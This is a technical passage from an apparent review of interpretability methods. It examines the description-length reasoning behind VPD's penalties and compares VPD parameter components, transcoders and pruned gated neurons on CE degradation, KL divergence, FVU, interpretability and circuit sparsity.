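Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy construction in which layers of 21 neurons implement 64 rank-one circuits. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share input or output neurons. Each group sums to a rank-one matrix, so M is as low with eight subcomponents as with 64. They also saw signs of the problem in some VPD decompositions, where subcomponents seemed to do one job when the activations lay strongly along v and an unrelated one when they lay strongly in the opposite direction.

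The remedy is a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is used. Bushnaq and colleagues justify its form by considering how precisely a sender must state the subcomponent's numbers.

Suppose that the sender uses b bits for each number. The rounding error in the subcomponent then has a size of about

δ = a₁ 2⁻ᵇ

for some constant a₁. Assume that this error does nothing at positions where the subcomponent is unimportant, and that at each position where it is important the KL divergence rises by about a₂δⁿ, for some constant a₂ and whole number n. If there are s such positions, keeping the total rise below a tolerance ε requires

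s a₂ (a₁ 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ < ε.

Taking logarithms and solving for b gives

b > (1/n) log₂s + constant

where the constant depends on a₁, a₂ and ε but not on s. Each doubling of the number of uses therefore adds 1/n bits to every number in the subcomponent. If the sender states the subcomponent afresh at each of its s uses, the total contains a term proportional to s log₂s. VPD adds 1 inside the logarithm for numerical stability.

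For example, suppose a subcomponent is important on 500 of 1,000 tokens and contains two circuits. The network needs each circuit on 250 tokens, but never both on the same token. Before dividing by N, the subcomponent's frequency term is 500 × log₂501, or about 4,484. If the circuits are split into two subcomponents, the total is 2 × 250 × log₂251, or about 3,986. M is the same in both cases, so the split lowers the loss. In the toy construction with 64 circuits, separating the eight circuits in a group saves about three bits per use.

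Splitting a subcomponent reduces the penalty less if the circuits overlap, because positions where both are active count once for a joint subcomponent and twice for separate ones. With F weighted half as heavily as M, as in VPD, the split in the example no longer reduces the penalty once the circuits overlap on about 40 of their 250 tokens. If both circuits were active on all 1,000 tokens, splitting them would double the penalty. A comment under the online announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledges that the method would therefore have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them at every position.

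The derivation requires the sender to transmit a subcomponent's numbers every time the network uses it, whereas in the SAE code she transmits the decoder only once. If she sent each subcomponent only once, splitting one would add bits, because she would have to send two sets of numbers instead of one. Naming the separated pieces would also take more bits, since halving a piece's frequency lengthens its codeword in an entropy code by about one bit. F therefore measures description length for someone who studies each position in isolation, while a receiver who keeps the dictionary would prefer to leave the subcomponent unsplit.

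The derivation also assumes that errors of the same size are equally harmful in every subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their choice of the term as "largely motivated by empirical iteration" and offer the argument about precision only as some theoretical support.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may involve several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a step after training that groups subcomponents into full parameter components. A group is in use at a position if at least one of its members has a causal importance above 0.01 there. Suppose that there are k groups, and that group i is in use at sᵢ positions and contains rᵢ subcomponents. The description length of the grouping is

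Σ sᵢ (log₂k + α rᵢ).

Summing APD's formula over a dataset gives the same expression, but α has a new meaning. The sender doesn't need to transmit attributions, because the receiver can run the network on the input and see how strongly each subcomponent responds. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two kinds of receiver. One studies a whole dataset and gets the groups in advance, so each use then takes only an index of log₂k bits. The other studies a single position and needs the matrices themselves, whose length grows with their rank. The value of α sets how much the length of the matrices counts. Before any grouping, the indices of the 205 subcomponents that the four-layer model needs at an average position take about 2,700 bits.

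To see when grouping pays, take two subcomponents that are each in use at s positions. Let c be the share of one's positions at which the other is also in use. Separately they cost

2s (log₂k + α).

A merged group is in use wherever either member is. It has a rank of 2 and is in use at 2s − cs positions, so it costs

(2 − c)s (log₂k + 2α)

if k is large enough that losing one group hardly changes log₂k. The merged cost is lower when

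α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂k) / 2.

With 10,000 groups and α = 1, merging the subcomponents reduces description length if they coincide on more than 13 per cent of their uses. The threshold is 60 per cent at α = 10 and 94 per cent at α = 100.

The paper's notation is ambiguous in the formula for merging two groups, where the symbol for the merged group's count is the one Bushnaq and colleagues had defined as the number of positions where both groups are in use. With that count, merging would always reduce the description length, and two groups that are never in use together would add nothing to it once merged. Their definition of when a group is in use requires the count of positions where either group is in use, and only that count leads to the threshold they give.

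The approximation about k matters because every merge slightly shortens the indices of all the other groups. If 205 of 10,000 groups are in use at each of a million positions, reducing the number of groups to 9,999 saves about 30,000 bits in total. Merging two subcomponents that are each in use at 100 of these positions, and never together, adds only 200α bits. Under the full formula, the merge therefore shortens the description unless α is above about 148, even though the two subcomponents are unrelated. An entropy code would largely avoid this effect, since a rare group with a long codeword hardly lengthens the codewords of common ones.

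Finding the best grouping is also difficult. Bushnaq and colleagues merge two groups at a time. They choose each pair at random but favour merges that give a shorter description length, so that one bad early choice is less likely to determine the final grouping. They continue until only one group is left, then go back to the point where merging stopped reducing the description length.

Grouping subcomponents reduces the measured description length only if they are important at the same position. Attention moves information between positions, so two parts of one attention mechanism may never be important at the same place, and the method would then not benefit from grouping them. Training also tests subcomponents one by one, before grouping them. Two that could safely be removed together, but not separately, both count as important, which may make the lists longer than necessary.

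Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they seldom used the groups in their analyses because they could interpret most subcomponents without them. The lengths they report for VPD are therefore mainly counts of subcomponents rather than values computed from the MDL formula.

### A short list of parameters and a short computation

VPD minimises the description length of the parameters that take part in a network's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a proxy for their aim, a short description of the computation itself, meaning the nonlinear steps that lead from the input to the output. Even a perfect count of these bits would therefore measure the parameters rather than the computation.

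The difference comes from the nonlinear functions between the weight matrices. Suppose two subcomponents feed the same neuron, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If one contributes 1 and the other −1, the neuron outputs 0. Applying the same function to each contribution separately would give 1 and 0, which sum to 1. Someone who understood each subcomponent alone would still have to work out their joint effect. Ten subcomponents that feed ten separate sets of neurons are therefore easier to understand than ten that feed the same neurons, but VPD's length terms can be identical for both. In the terms Ayonrinde and colleagues used for SAEs, subcomponents satisfy independent additivity only as far as the next nonlinear function.

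Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. They use the limit on rank and the penalty on frequent use as substitutes, but have no reason to think these are the best ones. The frequency penalty corrects one way in which rank fails to measure complexity, but there may be others that nobody has noticed. Their preliminary analysis suggests that subcomponents may interact at neurons in simpler ways than the worst case allows. They suspect that training encourages this, since removing many subcomponents freely would be hard if they all interacted, but they describe the evidence as far from definitive.

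## Which wins on the same language model, parameter components or transcoders?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on their four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy (CE) loss rose. One replacement kept only VPD's active subcomponents of the MLP matrices. The others used either per-layer transcoders, which each reconstruct the output of one MLP, or cross-layer transcoders. VPD clearly beat transcoders trained to reconstruct activations, but it had no such lead over transcoders trained to match the network's output.

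### Each method with its usual objective

Transcoders normally learn to minimise the squared error in each MLP's output. Bushnaq and colleagues trained them this way with dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 latents active per token. All used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

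Counting active units is awkward because the units differ in scope. A transcoder latent spans a whole MLP, from input to output. A VPD subcomponent belongs to only one of the MLP's two matrices, so describing the MLP requires subcomponents from both. A cross-layer latent can contribute to the outputs of up to four MLPs. The paper therefore plots CE degradation against three different counts. The table below gives these counts, calculated from the network's dimensions, for transcoders with k active latents in each layer and a VPD account with r active subcomponents in each matrix.

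| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | k | k | r |
| Active units per MLP output | k | 2.5k on average | 2r |
| Active parameters per MLP | 1,536k | 2,688k on average | 7,680r |

A per-layer latent has 1,536 parameters, 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, with 768 on one side and 3,072 on the other. One subcomponent in each of the two MLP matrices therefore adds as many active parameters as five per-layer latents.

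VPD Pareto-dominated both kinds of transcoder under all three counts, including the one least favourable to VPD, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a count that favours it. However, none of the three counts is in bits.

The comparison covers only a short stretch of VPD's frontier. Each transcoder point is a separately trained dictionary, whereas VPD's points all come from one decomposition with different cut-offs on causal importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues apply such cut-offs to the whole network, raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 increases the loss only from 2.94 to 3.02. We therefore don't know how VPD would compare if someone trained it to give much shorter or much more accurate accounts.

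VPD is also trained on KL divergence at the network's output, which is close to what CE degradation measures, while transcoders are trained on squared error, which also penalises mistakes that later layers ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this difference arguably makes the comparison somewhat unfair to transcoders.

### Transcoders that learn to match the output

In an appendix, the paper retrains the transcoders on KL divergence, with 8, 16 or 32 latents active. Training several transcoders together, rather than each on its own layer separately, requires choosing whether the second transcoder receives activations that contain the first one's error or the activations that the original network would have produced. The paper uses three protocols for this.

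- *Error-propagating*: transcoders replace all four MLPs, and each encoder receives the replacement model's own activations, including the errors of earlier layers.
- *Clean-input*: transcoders replace all four MLPs, but each encoder receives the activations of the original network.
- *Single-layer*: a transcoder replaces one MLP while the rest of the network stays intact, and the score is the average over the four layers.

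Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders under each of the three protocols, and cross-layer transcoders under the two that replace every MLP. They tested every transcoder under all three protocols. They report the following CE degradations for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

| Account | Tested as trained | Tested under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
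| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |
| VPD, causal importance above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 under all three | |

Cross-layer transcoders followed the same pattern. A degradation of 2.9 to 3.5 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to between 3 and 6 per cent of its original value, so these replacement models have lost most of the network's ability to predict text.

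The transcoders fail in this way because they learn to correct one another. Suppose the first MLP writes 10 along some direction but its transcoder writes only 8. If the first and second transcoders are trained together on the final output, the second can learn to add the missing 2. The total is then right, but if the original first MLP is put back, the total becomes 12. In the clean-input protocol, a later transcoder can also read what the original MLPs wrote and supply whatever the earlier transcoders left out. It can't do this when it receives only the replacement model's activations.

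VPD no longer dominates when each transcoder is tested under the protocol it was trained for. Under the clean-input protocol, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents reach about 0.23, against about 0.42 for VPD. Transcoders also win under the single-layer protocol, and the best of them is about level with VPD under the error-propagating protocol. But no transcoder does well under all three, so someone who needed one account for all of them would choose VPD, whose worst result is about 0.42. In their online announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues say only that VPD "compares somewhat favourably" with transcoders.

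How length is counted matters more in this control than in the original comparison. VPD averages 8.5 active subcomponents per matrix across the whole network. If the MLP matrices are typical, counting units per module makes a transcoder with 32 active latents almost four times as long as VPD. But VPD's active subcomponents have as many parameters as 43 latents, so counting active parameters makes the same transcoder shorter than VPD. It is also more accurate under the clean-input protocol.

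Training transcoders on the output also seems to make their latents harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test, in which a language model sees several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. VPD subcomponents with a causal importance above 0.1 scored about as well as latents from transcoders trained on squared error, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the output. Transcoders trained on the output also varied more between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each latent to the most similar one from a run with a different random start, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on squared error but 0.44 for those trained on the output. VPD's reading and writing vectors scored 0.52 and 0.48. Researchers don't usually interpret the transcoders trained on the output, which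 are the ones that compete best with VPD on accuracy.

### Does stability show faithfulness?

Bushnaq and colleagues interpret VPD's stability as a sign of mechanistic faithfulness, because a perfect copy of each MLP would have no errors to pass on and so would score the same under every protocol. They would expect a faithful decomposition to score lower in some matched tests, as VPD does, since a decomposition that compensates for a particular pattern of errors will do better when that pattern is present.

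This is a convincing criticism of the transcoders, because a dictionary that works only when the other dictionaries produce their usual errors is a poor description of its own MLP. It is less clear that stability shows VPD is faithful, because VPD's training already included conditions like those in all three tests. Training masks a random subset of the matrices, sometimes only one and sometimes nearly all 24, in which case errors pass from layer to layer.

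The VPD paper mentions this variety as one cause of VPD's stability, but gives more weight to VPD's subcomponents summing to the original weights and using the network's own nonlinear functions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each transcoder was trained under only one protocol. A better test would train transcoders on a random mixture of protocols. If these also became stable, that would suggest VPD's stability comes more from its training than from its units. Testing the squared-error transcoders under all three protocols would also help, since their training didn't reward them for correcting one another.

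With VPD, replacing one MLP does about as much harm as replacing four. If the errors in each layer were independent, replacing one should do less harm, as it does for the transcoders trained under the single-layer protocol. Keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raises the loss by 0.23, which is less than the 0.32 to 0.42 reported for the MLPs alone. The paper's account of the comparison doesn't explain this. The two evaluations may differ in some detail, but if they are comparable, masking more of the network does less damage, which would suggest that VPD's masked layers also compensate for one another, though much less than the transcoders do.

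### Unequal training and unequal information

VPD trained on about 26 times as much text as the transcoders did. Its training ran for 400,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13.1 billion tokens. This is a quarter of the 52 billion tokens used to train the language model itself. The transcoders trained on 500 million tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues list these settings but don't discuss the gap in either the main comparison or the control.

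Training both methods on the same number of tokens would not necessarily be fair either. VPD also decomposes the attention matrices and has to train its large auxiliary transformer, so it probably needs more data. It matters more whether the transcoders had stopped improving after 500 million tokens, and there is some reason to doubt that they had. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on 3.2 billion tokens, a budget chosen because the loss had levelled off by then. It used the first 820 million tokens to gradually lower the number of active latents to its final value. However, those transcoders were trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and transcoders for a four-layer model may need less training.

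If longer training helped the transcoders, it would weaken VPD's win in the original comparison. It would not restore VPD's dominance in the control, where transcoders trained on a twenty-sixth of the tokens were already enough to remove it.

The methods also use different information to choose their active units. A transcoder's encoder receives the input to one layer at one position. VPD's auxiliary transformer receives activations from every layer and position at once, so it can select subcomponents in the first MLP based on what the network computes later. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training directly on masks that keep only the important subcomponents would make an almost perfect reconstruction trivial, without showing that the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation. Random and adversarial masks make it harder to exploit the extra information this way, but the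 transcoders have no equivalent information at all. The description of the protocols specifies which activations each encoder receives, but not whether VPD's auxiliary transformer still receives the original network's activations in the error-propagating test.

### Loss in units of pretraining compute

A CE degradation of 0.23 is easier to interpret when converted to *pretraining compute recovered*. This is the share of the original network's total training compute that had been used when its loss equalled the replacement model's. A value of 10 per cent means that the replacement model predicts text no better than the original did a tenth of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues report these values for VPD across the whole network, always leaving out the remainder.

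| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original network has a loss of 2.71. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so the first 0.01 of degradation corresponds to 18 per cent less training compute. The scale therefore magnifies differences between good decompositions. In the MLP comparison, the best clean-input transcoders have a degradation of 0.18 and recover somewhere between 12 and 27 per cent of the compute, while VPD's degradation of 0.32 to 0.42 corresponds to less than 8 per cent.

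Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a reported value. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reports 10 per cent for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. VPD's 8 to 27 per cent seems better because it covers the whole network, but the comparison has several problems.

The 27 per cent was obtained with random masks, which leave about half of each unimportant subcomponent in place on average. Thousands of subcomponents therefore still contribute to the output, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a short description. Keeping only the 205 subcomponents needed at an average position recovers 11.8 per cent.

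The percentages also depend on how each network was trained, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that comparing them assumes both networks used their training compute about equally efficiently. Their own network saw about 780 tokens per parameter. Training such a small network for so long tends to flatten the end of the loss curve, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. The learning rate has the opposite effect. Because the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, a run planned to stop after a tenth of the compute would probably have reached a lower loss than the full run had at that point, so measuring against the full run makes the replacement model look better. Finally, a layer of GPT-4 may be much harder to rebuild than a layer of a small model. We therefore can't infer much from the closeness of 10 and 11.8 per cent about whether SAEs or parameter subcomponents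 are more accurate.

### An outside test and stronger transcoders

*Weights Read and Write Features* compares VPD with a transcoder on one weight matrix in each of three language models, giving both methods the same training budget of 2 billion tokens and an average of 32 active units. Its main results are much less favourable to VPD than the frontier comparison, but they concern interpretability and editing instead of CE degradation at different lengths, so they aren't a replication of it.

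| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder test, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Guessing would score 0.20 on the intruder test. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1 greatly improved VPD's scores on the four-layer model, but its scores on the two larger models stayed near chance. For the editing test, the researchers chose a latent from a separately trained SAE and removed the units that affected it most. They then measured how much the chosen latent changed relative to the others, and divided this by the result of removing the same number of random units. A value below 1 means the edit was less precise than a random one.

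These results are evidence against VPD on larger models, but they come from a paper that proposes a rival method. The training budget was also less than a sixth of what Bushnaq and colleagues used, and they report that several of VPD's settings need careful tuning for each new model. The low scores could therefore reflect too little training, poor settings, or a limit of the method.

Better transcoders could also change the comparison on the four-layer model. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tests skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. With dictionaries of 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents, skip transcoders gave a better combination of interpretability and CE degradation than ordinary transcoders. The linear path adds no length when length is measured in units per module, but when it is measured in active parameters,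 a full 768-by-768 matrix would add as much as 384 latents in every layer. A skip transcoder could therefore look much better than VPD by the first measure and much worse by the second.

Zhuo and colleagues improve cross-layer transcoders by ranking a token's latents from all layers together and keeping the strongest 360, so layers that are hard to reconstruct can use more. In Qwen3-8B-Base, this lowered the fraction of variance unexplained to 27.07 per cent, compared with 27.64 per cent when every layer had to use ten latents. According to their fitted scaling law, achieving the same improvement by adding latents would take about 17 per cent more of them. The gain might be smaller in a network with only four layers to divide the active latents among.

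They also found a weakness in BatchTopK, the design used in the comparison with VPD. BatchTopK selects latents across a batch during training, but afterwards it needs a fixed threshold for each latent to process a single text. In their cross-layer version, switching to thresholds raised the unexplained variance from 26.98 to 29.04 per cent. The number of active latents also fell from 360 to 289, which by the same scaling law would account for about 0.8 points of the rise. If the transcoders on the four-layer model had the same problem, a different design would make them more accurate at a given length. However, Zhuo and colleagues did not test VPD or measure CE degradation. Even a 17 per cent reduction in latents is small compared with the fivefold difference between counting units per module and counting active parameters.

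## Do learned dictionaries beat the network's own neurons?

Explaining a network with a learned dictionary requires training the dictionary and sending it to the receiver. A receiver who has the network's weights already has its neurons, so neurons are the baseline that a learned dictionary should beat.

In 2025, dictionaries seemed to beat the network's own neurons easily. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compared cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons on an 18-layer language model. To make the neurons sparse, they set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero, and they tried a range of thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder clearly beat the best neuron results on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability. When their largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the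 original model's on about half of the test prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite the paper as finding neurons worse on reconstruction and replacement.

However, a threshold on activations may be a poor way to choose neurons. In the language model Qwen 3, the threshold needed to keep a fixed number of neurons grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single threshold for the whole network would keep too few neurons in early layers or too many in late ones.

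### Making gated neurons sparse

Shabalin and Piotrowski built a stronger baseline for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, whose MLPs are *gated*. A gated MLP multiplies two numbers to get each neuron's activation:

a = σ(g) × u

Here g and u measure how strongly the layer's input lies along the neuron's gate and up vectors. The function σ is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large and positive. A large activation therefore usually requires a large positive g, while u can have either sign. If g and u are similar in size, the neuron responds most to the sum of the two vectors when u is positive, and to the up vector minus the gate vector when u is negative.

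Each neuron thus has two nearly perpendicular reading directions, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units, one for each sign. If a neuron means one thing when positive and another when negative, each meaning gets its own unit. The split doesn't change what the MLP computes, since only one of the two units can be active at a time.

They then keep the k strongest activations in each layer and set the others to zero, with k between 32 and 128. The pruned MLP has the form of a narrow transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B it has 20,480 units per layer, while the public transcoders for that model have 262,144.

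### One trained map changes the ranking

Pruning alone confirmed the 2025 finding. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. One likely reason is that Gemma 3 rescales each MLP's output, so removing most of the neurons also distorts the scale of the remaining output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore added a linear correction to each layer,

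ŷ = Wy + b

where y is the pruned MLP's output. They trained W and b for 10,000 steps on a mixture of FVU and KL divergence, without changing which neurons were active. This produced the split result mentioned at the start, with a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a higher FVU, and it held across the models they tested.

The paper also tests adding a direct linear path, like a skip transcoder's, and an extra learned rank-one matrix for each active neuron. These additions lowered FVU but not KL divergence, and on Gemma 3 4B they closed only part of the FVU gap. The paper's summary of all the models places transcoders between the versions with and without the direct path, which would mean that the version with the path beats transcoders on both measures in some models.

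The map W is a square matrix as wide as the activation vector. In Gemma 3 4B it has 2,560 × 2,560 entries, or about 6.6 million parameters per layer and 223 million across all 34 layers, which is 8 per cent of the size of the MLPs. The comparison plots accuracy against L0, so it counts neither the map's parameters nor those of the transcoders' dictionaries. A dictionary of 262,144 latents has 1.34 billion parameters per layer, about 200 times as many as the map, so counting both would help the neurons.

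The map also adds nothing to the message for each token. If the active neurons have strengths aᵢ and write along the vectors wᵢ, then

W(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …) = a₁(Ww₁) + a₂(Ww₂) + …

so the receiver can apply the map to every writing vector once, in advance. The direct path doesn't have this advantage, and in active parameters it adds as much as 1,280 latents in each layer.

The same algebra means that the units in the winning decomposition are no longer quite the network's own neurons. They read from the same directions as those neurons, but training has changed the directions they write to.

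Training also gives the neurons an advantage on KL divergence, the measure on which they do better. Their map was trained partly to reduce it, while Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no such training for the transcoders. On the four-layer model in the previous section, training transcoders on the network's output removed VPD's clear lead. A fairer test would add the same kind of map to a transcoder and train it on the same losses. The maps in different layers might also learn to correct one another's errors, and testing them one layer at a time could reveal this.

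### Why two measures of accuracy can disagree

Unlike FVU, KL divergence ignores errors in directions that later layers don't use. For a small error e in one layer's output,

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the network's final predictions are to each direction.

Suppose a layer's output has a variance of 9 along a direction that later layers ignore and a variance of 1 along a direction they use. A transcoder rebuilds the first direction perfectly but leaves a variance of 0.5 unexplained in the second, so its FVU is 0.5/10, or 0.05. A set of neurons leaves a variance of 3 unexplained in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, for an FVU of 0.31. The transcoder's FVU is about six times lower, but its KL divergence is five times higher.

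Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that much of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The two accounts were trained differently, which weakens this inference, but the extra terms support it because they improved FVU without changing KL divergence. The two measures also give conflicting results when only transcoders are compared. The table below compares four transcoder designs on Gemma 3 4B, each with 32 active latents.

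| Design | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Reading vectors start at neuron directions | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Extra loss pulls latents towards combinations of a few neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 |
| Latents can fire only when their assigned neuron is among the strongest | 0.221 | 1.15 |

The design with the worst FVU has the best KL divergence. The differences are small, but FVU would be an unreliable guide for choosing between these designs.

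### Latents that copy neurons

Transcoders and neurons may also be more similar than the comparison suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder latent a *neuron feature* if its reading and writing vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 8.9 per cent of the dictionary at the 0.6 cut-off but 63.8 per cent of all activations. In Gemma 3 27B the figures are 37.1 and 82.8 per cent. The share of activations is larger because neuron features fire, on average, over ten times as often as other latents. But they aren't exact copies of neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron,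 counting the neuron as firing only when it is among the 32 strongest.

The overlap could mean transcoders have found the network's real parts, or only that neurons are a convenient way to reduce squared error. One check is whether latents reappear when training starts from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with 64 active latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and counted a latent as stable if the other run had a close match.

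| Dictionary size | Stable latents | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78 per cent of stable latents are neuron features. A dictionary about 30 times larger has only about twice as many stable latents, roughly as many as the layer has signed neurons.

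The results were different for JumpReLU transcoders, which give each latent its own activation threshold. In a dictionary of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 were stable, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the stable latents therefore don't match any single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave them unexplained. The amount of overlap also depends partly on how transcoders are trained. In the first design, many latents that aren't neuron features stay close to their random starting values, which helps explain why they differ between runs. When the reading vectors started at neuron directions instead, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's reading direction rose from 11 to 92 per cent.

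Transcoders can also be checked against the MLP by comparing *Jacobians*. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input, and a faithful account of the MLP should have a similar one. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone give the same value, while its other latents alone give only about 0.05. The same number of top neurons, without any learned correction, does as well or better.

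This test favours neurons by design. The MLP's Jacobian is exactly the sum of one rank-one matrix per neuron, so selecting neurons selects terms of that sum, and latents that resemble neurons approximate those terms. A more neutral reference is the best possible matrix of the same rank, built from any components. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that the top neurons come fairly close to this limit, which is stronger evidence that they capture the layer's local behaviour. However, a Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes to the input.

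The effects are larger in arithmetic. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them lowers accuracy from about 94 to 23.6 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the activation space. Removing all 87 lowers accuracy to 30.6 per cent. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons lowers it to 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 has no noticeable effect. But removing the 24 along with the 63 lowers accuracy from 75.2 to 30.6 per cent, so they seem to matter as a backup or in combination, although Shabalin and Piotrowski dismiss them as artefacts of training.

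### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders beat neurons most clearly at detecting *bigrams*, specific pairs of words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they chose the single unit that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6 per cent of the pairs with transcoder latents and for essentially none with neurons. A neuron can help distinguish a pair from similar text without responding mainly to that pair.

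The size of the advantage depends on the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, latents passed the same check for 21.7 per cent of pairs when the transcoder was trained at several dictionary sizes at once, but for only 2.6 per cent with ordinary training. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B passed it for 20.1 per cent. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer into many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token, so it has many more neurons that can specialise.

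Neurons did better on broader concepts. Across 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, code and toxicity, a classifier using the single best neuron outscored one using the single best latent on average in all eight models tested. The score was the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, and neurons led by 0.011 to 0.071.

Neurons are also a weaker basis in early layers, where neuron features are much rarer in most of the Gemma transcoders, perhaps because more of the computation is in superposition. They are also harder to interpret outside their strongest activations. One test gave a language model ten texts for each of two units and measured how well it matched another text to the correct unit. Neurons scored about as well as latents when all the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the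 whole range.

Latents can combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, and each also responds to other things, such as "transparent" or "teddy". One transcoder has latents whose strongest examples are all the word "red". Each of these latents has a writing vector that is roughly a weighted sum of the writing vectors of a few of these neurons. But several such latents are active at once, so the list of active latents isn't obviously shorter than the list of neurons.

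Some transcoders also do better on the *replacement score*, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced for graphs of how units affect one another on a single prompt. The score is the share of the input's influence on the output that passes only through the account's units and not through its errors. On 30 prompts, public Gemma transcoders scored higher than the same number of neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token, but transcoders trained by Shabalin and Piotrowski did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski group this score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, so the result fits the general pattern that transcoders do better on reconstruction than on reproducing the model's predictions.

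### How many units a circuit needs

A *circuit* includes only the units that matter for one task, so it has an easier job than a replacement model, which has to work on all text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The parents", the model should rank "are" above "is". They scored each unit's effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

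Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference between the two verbs' scores before they become probabilities. Units outside the circuit are held at their average activations. Then

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no units) / (m with all units − m with no units).

A value of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the preference. *Completeness* is the same ratio when the circuit is held at its average and all other units are active. It should be 0. Plotting both against the number of units gives a frontier for one task.

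The frontier depended heavily on which numbers counted as neurons. Earlier studies used the entries of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the MLP's final multiplication, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and needed about 100 times fewer units. The earlier baseline therefore made neurons look much worse than they are.

The method for choosing units mattered too. With integrated gradients, which averages a unit's estimated effect over several steps between two inputs, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. With RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers when estimating effects, they no longer did, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The SAEs improved less with RelP and did no better than neurons overall, even though a circuit could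 include an SAE's whole reconstruction error as one unit.

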